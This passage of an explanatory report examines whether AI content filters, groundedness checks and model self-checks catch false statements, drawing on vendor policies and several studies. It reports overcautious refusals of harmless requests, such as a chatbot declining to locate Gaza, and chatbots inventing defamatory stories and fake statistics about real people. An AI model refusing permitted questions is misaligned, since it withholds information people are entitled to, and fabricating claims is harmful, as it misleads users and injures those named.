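| Sexual | sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services; sexual content involving anyone under 18 |
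| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Death, violence or injury; the same in graphic detail |

None of the 13 definitions mentions falsehood. Microsoft's four harm categories (hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm) and the six categories in AWS's content filter (hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack) don't mention it either.

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, most of them from a list by the industry consortium MLCommons. Two of the categories include falsehood in their definitions.

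| Code | Category | What belongs there | Must it be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing violence to people or animals | No |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | The same for fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking and others | No |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | The same for trafficking, assault, harassment and prostitution | No |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Describing, enabling or endorsing the sexual abuse of children | No |
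| S5 | Defamation | Verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation | Yes |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or presenting dangerous things as safe | Not for advice |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security | No |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Text that may violate someone's rights | No |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Enabling or encouraging chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | No |
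| S10 | Hate | Demeaning people for characteristics such as race or religion | No |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing it | No |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica | No |
| S13 | Elections | Factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes | Yes |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | No |

The labels follow from definitions like these. To apply OpenAI's violence category correctly, an annotator has to judge whether a text depicts violence, though OpenAI's information sheet does not reproduce the annotators' instructions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instruction that Llama Guard receives, which is a request to check for unsafe content "according to our safety policy", followed by the categories and the conversation. Developers can replace the categories with their own. The same reply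 may then be unsafe under one list and safe under another, even though the facts have not changed.

### What a filter's scores measure

Three figures describe how well a filter works.

- Recall is the share of violating texts that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really do violate the policy.

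On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it flagged 43 percent of unsafe replies and 3 percent of safe ones.

A filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common violations are. At Meta's rates, if 100 of 1,000 English replies break the policy, the filter would flag 69 of them along with 99 of the 900 acceptable replies, for a precision of 41 percent. If only 100 of 10,000 replies break the policy, it would still flag 69 of them, but also 1,089 acceptable ones, and precision would drop to 6 percent. A filter that does well on a test with many violations can therefore be wrong most of the time when it blocks something in ordinary use.

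Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. OpenAI summarises this trade-off with a single number per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect classifier. In tests from September 2024, its classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

All these figures need a "ground truth", a set of answers that the tester treats as correct. For a content filter, those answers are labels showing whether each text falls under the policy. The 31 percent that Llama Guard missed were policy violations, which for most categories has nothing to do with whether the text was true.

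A content filter decides what to block by applying a policy. Meta left competitors out of its results because their classifiers usually follow different policies, so a direct comparison is not possible. Two filters can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence and both be right under their own policies, whereas two fact-checking organisations with different house rules could still compare verdicts on whether unemployment rose last month. A filter's accuracy measures how well it applies its policy, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 95 percent accurate filter for a chatbot that gets half its dates wrong.

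### Rules that seem to require the truth

Neither published list has a general category for misinformation, although Full Fact includes it, qualified by "potentially", among the things that moderation tools are designed to catch. What the classifier has to do depends on how the developer writes the rule. If the rule bans discussing vaccines, the classifier only has to recognise a topic. If it bans the claim that vaccines cause autism, the classifier has to recognise one claim, which the developer has already judged false. If it bans any false statement about vaccines, the classifier has to judge whether each statement is true.

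Microsoft's policy classes texts that deny well-documented atrocities, such as the Holocaust, as hate of medium severity. The classifier only has to recognise denial, because historians established the facts long before Microsoft wrote the policy. Blocking these texts can look like fact-checking because they are false, but the rule doesn't cover false statements that aren't denial, such as a wrong date for the liberation of a camp.

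Microsoft's examples also include the claim that physical punishment does children no harm, which could be tested against research. Microsoft uses it to illustrate low-severity violence, a level that includes "opinionated views", and the filter would let it pass at the default setting for text.

Llama Guard's elections category does require a judgement of truth, because it covers incorrect information about the time, place or manner of voting. "Polling stations close at 8 p.m." may be right in one state and wrong in another, and it can become wrong everywhere if the law changes. The classifier receives the conversation and the list of categories but no electoral calendar, so it must rely on what it learned in training. This is closer to a self-check than to a source check, except that a second model does the checking. The category doesn't cover false claims about a candidate's record, because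 they are not about electoral systems or processes.

A statement is defamatory if it is false and injures someone's reputation. A classifier can often tell from the words alone that "the mayor took bribes" would injure a reputation, but it needs evidence such as court records to tell whether the sentence is false. If a court has convicted the mayor of bribery, the sentence is not defamatory. Without such records, a classifier may flag accusations in general or rely on what its training text contained about that mayor.

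Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard may need factual, up-to-date knowledge to judge defamation, elections and intellectual property. It considers the classifier a good baseline for general use but recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter a great deal. The published recall is an average over 13 categories, so it does not separately measure how well the classifier handles defamation and elections, the two categories that depend on falsehood.

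The rule on specialized medical advice depends mostly on topic, so it covers a correct dose as well as a dangerous one. The same category also includes replies that present dangerous activities or objects as safe, and applying that part takes some knowledge of what is dangerous. The shorter wording on Meta's page about prompts omits this part, so a developer who copies it gets a rule about topics only.

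A filter can compare text with outside material without checking whether the text is true. Microsoft's "protected material" filter detects copies of known text, such as song lyrics and articles. It would flag a copied article whether or not the article was accurate.

### Groundedness detection as a separate function

Some companies that sell content filters also offer a separately configured check for unsupported statements. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists "contextual grounding checks" as a different safeguard from content filters, denied topics and word filters. The terminology is confusing because AWS calls all of these safeguards filters.

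A content filter can work on a message or a reply by itself. A grounding check needs a source text, the user's question and the reply, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. In AWS's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The reply "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score because it contradicts the source. "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but gets a low relevance score because it does not answer the question.

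If the grounding threshold is 0.7, AWS blocks replies that score lower, whereas a high score for violence is a reason to block. By default, filters other than the grounding check don't check the source text.

Microsoft's equivalent is part of Azure AI Content Safety. It appears in the same table of risks as hate and violence, with a note that it requires documents. It can also rewrite a reply. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the reply dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065, and the function changes the date to 1066 to match the source.

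| | Content filter | Groundedness detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | A message or a reply | A reply, source documents and, for question answering, the question |
| What it compares the text with | The categories of a policy | The documents supplied |
| What counts as a correct result | Agreement with the policy | Agreement with the documents |
| Can it run without documents? | Yes | No |

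AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a reply with logical rules the developer writes. A shop could use them to make sure that its chatbot recommends only products in stock. The developer again has to supply the standard, so the reliability of the checks depends on the quality of the rules.

Turning on a content filter therefore does not give a chatbot a groundedness check, which has its own limit. When Microsoft launched the correction feature, it stressed that the tool improves reliability but does not guarantee perfect results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. Microsoft also tells developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. If the source in the Hastings example had given 1065, a reply with the correct date would have been ungrounded.

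## What filters do to true and false statements

An answer can be true or false, and a filter can pass it or block it, which gives four combinations.

| | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Charles Darwin" as the author of *The Origin of Species* | The location of Gaza, which Google's Gemini declined to give in 2024 |
| **False** | "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace | The claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, once OpenAI had blocked his name |

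The Obama answer passes because the usual filter categories don't include wrong birthplaces. The Gaza answer was withheld because of its subject. In the Gizmodo test that Quartz published, Gemini suggested using Google Search for up-to-date information, although saying where Gaza is doesn't require any. Of the five chatbots, only Gemini declined to say whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP, which economists can study, or whether Donald Trump is a fascist, which depends largely on what the word means.

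Refusals learned in training can also block true answers. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models are more likely to refuse a harmless question the closer its meaning is to a "refusal trigger", a cue the models have learned to associate with refusing. For this reason, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer program. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, so they may have missed replies that politely avoided the question.

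### Two illustrative calculations

Both calculations use invented numbers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 10 percent of them are false. A content filter blocks 55 answers for reasons such as violence or insults. If 10 percent of the blocked answers are also false, the filter removes five or six false answers and about 50 true ones. About 10 percent of the remaining 945 answers are still false.

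The result would differ if the filter happened to block mostly false answers or mostly true ones. If all 55 were false, the error rate would fall to 4.8 percent (45 of 945). If all 55 were true, it would rise to 10.6 percent (100 of 945). In general, if F of N answers are false and the filter blocks b answers, f of them false, the error rate changes as follows:

before: F / N

after: (F − f) / (N − b)

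A filter lowers the share of false answers among those it lets through only if the answers it blocks are false more often than answers in general.

A ban on a whole topic can meet this condition. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are about elections, and 30 percent of those are false, compared with 5 percent of the other 900.

| | Answers | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 100 | 30 | 30% |
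| Other topics | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All, before the ban | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| All, after the ban | 900 | 45 | 5% |

The ban cuts the error rate by a third but also blocks 70 true answers. The error rate falls only because the election answers were false more often than the rest. If only two of them had been false, the same ban would have raised the overall error rate from 4.7 to 5 percent. So a chatbot's accuracy may improve after its developer adds a filter, even though the filter does not check facts.

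### What 700,000 replies can show

Lipphardt and colleagues measured how often models moderate their replies. They collected 1,118 questions and statements that they expected models to moderate, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally unsafe subjects such as bomb-making. They translated these prompts, sent a selection to online models through connections in 12 countries, and ran downloadable models on their own machines. Three language models voted on whether each reply was a complete refusal. Two language models and a specially trained classifier looked for evasive, partial and other "soft" moderation.

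Models moderated about 70 percent of replies on generally unsafe subjects and 53 percent on hate speech, but only 17 percent on politics and 13 percent on religion.

Replies to requests from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0 percent against an average of 29.8 percent, but that figure covers only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok, because OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there. The choice of models may account for much of the difference, since moderation rates in the study ranged from 21 percent for GPT-4.1 to 38 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Comparing one model's replies across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50 percent of replies about German politics when the request came from India, about 35 percent when it came from Germany and about 29 percent when it came from Brazil.

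Moderation rates also varied by language. Models moderated 34 percent of replies to Zulu prompts, 28 percent to German ones and 22 percent to Portuguese ones. The researchers speculate that the models were trained on little Zulu text and err on the side of caution.

A question about German politics has the same correct answer in India as in Brazil, so the differences between places suggest that something other than truth affects moderation. But the study can't show how many of the moderated answers would have been true, because nobody knows what a model would have written if it hadn't refused. Its definition of moderation also includes misinformation, so a false answer can raise a model's moderation rate. The researchers even classed a direct reply as soft moderation when Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed with a statement that gay people are a burden on society.

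The study's error rates are based on judgements by ChatGPT and Gemini, and models from the same two families were among the most accurate. The researchers reviewed more than 200 of the judgements by hand and agreed with all of them, which supports the results but does not rule out a shared blind spot. GPT-4.1 moderated least and had one of the lowest error rates, at 1.9 percent. Heavy moderation was evidently not necessary for accuracy among these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

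### Political censorship

Some filters are designed to block true statements. Rules that China introduced in 2023 require companies to keep politically prohibited content out of their AI services. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. With prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

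Pan and Xu also counted replies that were "completely inaccurate", meaning they lacked the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and had been under arrest. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent, while the American models ranged from 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had a rate of only 8 percent, so more refusals did not always mean more inaccuracy.

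Some of the inaccurate replies disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few contained invented facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while imprisoned by the Chinese government, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. An invented answer is worse for the reader than a refusal, which makes it obvious that something is missing. Pan and Xu treat such replies as a sign of censorship, though a single invented biography could also be an ordinary hallucination.

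The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. It was also larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model, so differences in training text are unlikely to explain all of it. Pan and Xu do not conclude that regulation caused the gap, because they only observed finished models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, come closer to isolating what triggers a refusal. They varied only the setting of a political request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. These models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. A request for help organising a rally is neither true nor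 false, so fact-checking could not produce this pattern.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses factually grounded claims that are critical of China, such as the statement that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A filter that blocked only falsehoods would let these through. Ten of the 19 models tested treated them much like other political content, with compliance falling by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with them (83 percent) than with harmless political claims (70 percent). The paper attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to censorship.

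Refusal counts can include abstentions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some replies counted as refusals only because the model had said it did not know the person. For an obscure politician, that may be the most truthful answer available.

### Blocked names and false personal data

OpenAI has blocked a false statement instead of correcting it. In 2023 Brian Hood threatened to sue because ChatGPT had generated the claim that he had been in prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and added a fixed filter on his name, according to TechSpot.

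The practice became widely known in late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter. Willison (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He adds that the problem affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's interface for software developers. The block was therefore part of the system around the language model, which could still generate the names.

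Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, as 404 Media reported. Blocking his name stops ChatGPT from repeating that story, but also from giving a correct list of his books. Zittrain, another law professor and the director of the Berkman Klein Center, pointed out that ChatGPT failed on any question whose answer was his name (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

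A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that the block on "David Mayer" may have concerned a theatre historian who had been confused with somebody else on terrorist watch lists, but many other people have that name. OpenAI soon removed that block, but the other five names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

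Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, concern what happens when somebody asks for a correction. The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

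According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date. noyb reports that the company said it could block data on prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him. It could not replace the wrong date with the right one. This account comes from the organisation that brought the complaint, but it matches the way the name filters worked.

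The other complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much more serious error. According to Fortune (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included real details of his life, and no filter stopped it.

The murder story disappeared from ChatGPT's answers about Holmen after OpenAI gave it access to web search, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. Evidence from outside the model had changed the answer, possibly without any change to the model itself. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb suspects the training data behind the error is still there. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland's Data Protection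 Commission now has the case.

OpenAI's methods have since become more precise. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published their findings on the company in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The Office's accompanying summary, *Backgrounder*, describes two measures. OpenAI handles correction requests through web search, which lets the model use current public information about the person. It has also developed a way to block particular details about a public figure while leaving the rest available. In 2024, noyb had reported that OpenAI could not do this.

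Only the search measure can supply a correct birthday. Blocking details serves privacy as well as accuracy, and for privacy, blocking the true details may matter most. OpenAI has also agreed to test whether its models decline to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. If that protection works, it will deliberately block correct dates.

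### Safety training and truthfulness

When refusals come from training, the same network stores both the model's knowledge and its learned refusals, so changing one could affect the other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues tested this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), using small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The researchers first trained a small add-on to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activations linked with wrong answers. They then pushed the activations the opposite way, with increasing strength, and measured accuracy on held-back TruthfulQA questions and the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongReject, and an older version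 of Llama Guard judged the replies.

| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged model) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, accuracy nearly doubled and the model largely stopped refusing requests. At the two weakest settings, neither changed much. The trade-off is therefore large only at strong settings, which may affect more in the model than its truthfulness. Two earlier methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe replies.

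Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to attention heads, components of the network that pass information between tokens. Some heads that contributed to wrong answers also contributed to refusals. When the researchers altered the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, unsafe replies increased.

They also looked for a way to avoid the trade-off. Their method identifies the directions linked with refusal and keeps further training from changing them. If g is the change that a training step would make to the network, and Π(g) is the part of it that lies in those directions, the method applies only what is left:

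g⊥ = g − Π(g)

They trained the model on harmless common-sense questions, with and without this protection. The share of AdvBench requests that received unsafe replies was 0.77 percent before training, 9.23 percent after ordinary training and 0.58 percent after training with the protection. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model scored 34.8 percent before training, 34.6 percent after ordinary training and 36.5 percent with the protection. Ordinary training weakened the model's refusals without making it more truthful. With the protection, the model kept its refusals and became slightly more truthful, so the trade-off is evidently not inevitable.

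The paper overstates one benefit. It reports that average accuracy on seven tasks was 19 points higher with the protection than with ordinary training. But its seven scores for ordinary training average 68.7 percent, not 56.15 as printed, so the gain is about 6 points.

This evidence also comes from two small models, and it mostly shows how truthfulness affects refusal, not how refusal affects truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues made a model more truthful and found that it refused less. They conclude that overly aggressive safety training can suppress knowledge, but they did not train a model to refuse more and compare its truthfulness with that of an otherwise identical model.

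One of their own examples shows how a model could refuse less often without being more truthful. The safety-trained model declines to answer a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" alternative gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, which would be very unlikely in real statistics, so the model probably made them up. The refusal may therefore have blocked a false answer.

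### How far filters can prevent harmful falsehoods

A defender of filters could reply that some falsehoods do more harm than others. A wrong closing time for a polling station can stop somebody from voting, while a voter who gets no answer can look up the time on an official website. In the invented election example, the ban withholds 70 true answers and 30 false ones. The ban is worthwhile if the average false answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as the average true answer does good (70 divided by 30). A link to the electoral authority would make the ban easier to justify, because users would lose less when an answer is withheld.

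This is a reasonable argument for blocking some topics, and the Hood case is a reasonable example of blocking a known falsehood about a person. Filters can also decline a request that is openly for disinformation, since its purpose is clear without checking the facts.

They have not done this consistently. In a 2025 study, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused a significant number of requests. All three were much more likely to refuse requests to write as a right-wing persona than as a left-wing one, and they often differed in which other requests they refused. These models are now old. Their refusals depended partly on the persona's politics, which has no bearing on whether a claim is false.

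Filters are weakest against new falsehoods. OpenAI could block Hood's name because he had complained. The story about Holmen was new when ChatGPT generated it, so no list of known false claims could have contained it. A broad rule against accusing named people of murder would have blocked the story, but it would also have blocked true accounts of murder convictions.

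## Testing whether a model can recognise its own errors

Unlike a list of known falsehoods, a language model has learned about the world in training. If it can apply that knowledge to its own answers, it may reject some false ones without a search. Researchers have tested this largely with trivia questions, because the answers are short and easy to mark.

### Three ways to look for a self-check

The simplest test is to measure the model's confidence in its answers. Researchers ask the model how sure it is, or calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer. Either value is useful if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

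Researchers can also show the model its answer and ask whether the answer is correct. This comes closest to an ordinary self-check, because the model can judge its answer wrong and then answer again.

A probe, which uses the model's internal activations, doesn't need a verdict in words. In its usual form it computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h values are the activations at one token and one layer of the network, and training sets the probe's weights w. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements score high along that direction and false ones score low, researchers call it a truth direction. Using a probe requires access to the network's activations, which ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

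Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the probability that their own answers were true. They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would know the answer. Early truth probes, which use a model's internal activations to classify statements as true or false, date from about the same time. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes developed by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell did badly on negated statements, but in 2024 Marks and Tegmark reported directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence structures.

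### A model that marks its own answers

Gemma 3 27B is a Google model with 27 billion adjustable numbers that anyone can download. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 questions to it from TriviaQA, a standard collection of trivia. Each question went through three steps:

1. The model gives a short answer without any reasoning and picks one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
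2. In a new prompt, it sees the question and its answer, and it must reply with Y (correct) or N (incorrect).
3. It sees its verdict as well, and says what it now believes the correct answer to be.

The software always picked the most probable token, so a better second answer could not come from a luckier draw.

Gemma answered 75.5 percent of the questions correctly at the first attempt. It then confirmed 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. The approximate numbers for every 1,000 answers are as follows:

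| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confirms | 740 | 167 | 907 |
| Model rejects | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Total | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

When Gemma confirms one of its answers, the answer is right about 82 percent of the time (740 of 907), only slightly more often than an answer it has not been asked to check. Its rejections are much more informative, because 84 percent of the answers it rejects are wrong. But it rarely rejects an answer, so it misses about two thirds of its errors. Even so, it gives 818 correct verdicts, compared with the 755 it would give by confirming every answer.

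The verdict also affected whether Gemma changed its answer. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had confirmed. That is about 120 changed answers per 1,000 questions, and roughly a third of the new answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, a net gain of 37 correct answers per 1,000. This counts as a self-check by the standard set at the start, and it removed about 15 percent of the errors.

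Part of that gain may come from the length of the second answers. The first answers were a few tokens long, while the second often contained reasoning and hedging, and writing more text can itself help a model answer correctly. Longer answers are also harder to mark. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers and agreed with a simple text comparison on 93 percent of first answers but only 84 percent of second ones. Having the model answer again at length, without first judging its original answer, would help to separate these explanations.

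Other attempts at self-correction have made answers worse. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models failed to correct reasoning errors and sometimes lost accuracy, and a 2025 study in which accuracy fell after the researchers asked "are you sure, think again". Many users type something similar when they doubt a chatbot. This wording may lead a model to change even a correct answer, whereas a neutral request for a verdict allows it to confirm the answer.

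The trivia results held up in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy was 58.5 percent on the first attempt and 63.2 percent on the second. It confirmed 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, so about 73 percent of the answers it confirmed were right. Qwen caught a larger share of its errors than Gemma did, but its confirmed answers were less likely to be right because it made more errors in the first place.

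The self-check was much weaker on a task where Gemma had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. On the neutral cases, Gemma confirmed only 55 percent of its right answers, and 34 percent of its wrong ones. Among the answers it confirmed, it was slightly more confident in the wrong ones. How well a model checks its trivia answers therefore doesn't show how well it can check itself in general.

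Gemma was better at rejecting another model's wrong answers than its own. GPT-4o supplied three kinds of false answer to 1,929 of the trivia questions, each labelled "the candidate's answer" in the prompt. Gemma accepted 31 percent of the plausible ones, 11 percent of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of those from an unrelated field. It accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. This gap can be explained without assuming that Gemma favours its own answers. Gemma knew the right answer to most of these questions, so it could reject GPT-4o's false answers by comparison. Its own wrong answers come, by definition, from questions on which it did not produce the right one.

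### The signal after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues explain the self-check with a theory from research on human decisions. In a "first-order" system, one signal both selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. The selected answer always has the strongest signal, so the signal can't indicate that another answer is better. A "second-order" system evaluates the finished answer separately and can identify it as wrong. People do something similar when they can't recall a name but recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

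For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. The model's stated confidence and its verdicts on its answers add information to this signal, so it can't be the only one. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject at about chance level (AUROC about 0.5), while its stated confidence did better (about 0.7).

The theory is less helpful on whether the answer is right, which matters most to a reader. On that question, the token probabilities scored 0.76 and the stated confidence 0.74. A first-order signal can't favour a different answer, but it can be weak, and an answer chosen with a low probability is more likely to be wrong.

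To find the second signal, the researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break that follows the answer in the prompt. At this token, the network has processed the question and the answer but not yet the request to verify the answer. A probe at layer 30 of 62 still predicted whether Gemma would reply Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. On wrong answers alone, the AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities.

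These very high scores measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is "yes" for two thirds of the wrong answers. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but they base this on a comparison of how well verdicts can be predicted.

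They also trained a probe to predict which changed answers would be correct. Confidence and the strength of the verdict did not help predict this (0.475 in combination). The probe reached 0.614, so given one error that Gemma could fix and one it couldn't, it would rank them correctly about 61 percent of the time. That is a weak signal, though the same test gave 0.679 in Qwen and 0.862 on the sentence task.

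A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for use, the researchers interfered with the network on 1,000 questions and measured the effect with d′, a standard index of how well somebody tells two things apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

The function z converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. If a model confirms right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. On these questions, Gemma's d′ was 1.17.

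The researchers first replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so the network no longer received the real answer. Gemma's d′ fell to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of it, as did restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35, just before the verdict. Restoring two tokens in between had no effect, although a probe could also predict the verdict from them.

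In the reverse experiment, they left the answer in place and erased the line break, the answer's last token, or both. Erasing the line break alone had no effect. Erasing the answer's last token at layer 22 destroyed the model's ability to recognise its errors (d′ of −0.21). At layer 27, erasing both positions did more damage (d′ of 0.31) than erasing the last token alone (0.82). The two positions evidently hold overlapping information, and the line break is sufficient but not necessary for recognising errors.

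This goes further than most work with probes because it shows that the network uses something stored at that position. Levinstein and Herrmann make such use one of their conditions for calling a signal a belief. It is harder to tell what the network uses, because the activations at the line break may contain the answer itself as well as an evaluation of it, and restoring them would restore both.

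### Errors that resemble knowledge

Two thirds of Gemma's wrong answers passed its own check, so they must have had something in common with its right ones. To explain such errors, Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal states mostly show whether it is recalling something it learned, and that what it recalls can be wrong.

They distinguish two kinds of false answer. The "Chicago" answer about Barack Obama's birthplace is an associated hallucination, because the model uses a strong link for the wrong question. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" is an unassociated hallucination. The model knows nothing about this person and generates a plausible city. (The paper's example of the Chicago link leading to a true statement is that Obama studied there. In fact he taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, which shows how easily such links mislead people too.)

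Cheang and colleagues tested two small models on 12,293 questions about the fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. The models were Llama-3-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model generates the answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, the model had relied heavily on what it associates with the name, and they classed the error as associated.

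Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up only 16 percent of all errors, but they were more common in answers about well-known people. They rose from 1 percent of answers about the least-known group to 14 percent about the best-known, while unassociated hallucinations fell from 94 to 34 percent. People ask chatbots about famous subjects more than obscure ones, so associated hallucinations are probably more common in ordinary use than in this dataset.

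The researchers then traced how Llama produced each kind of answer. When Llama recalls a fact, its early layers retrieve learned information about the name, its middle layers pass this information to the end of the sentence, and its upper layers select the answer. Associated hallucinations were produced through the same steps, with about the same strength. Unassociated hallucinations relied much less on the name.

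Methods for detecting errors worked well on one kind of hallucination and poorly on the other. These are the AUROC scores for telling each kind from correct answers in Llama.

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name when answering | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
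| How well known the person is | 0.48 | 0.87 |

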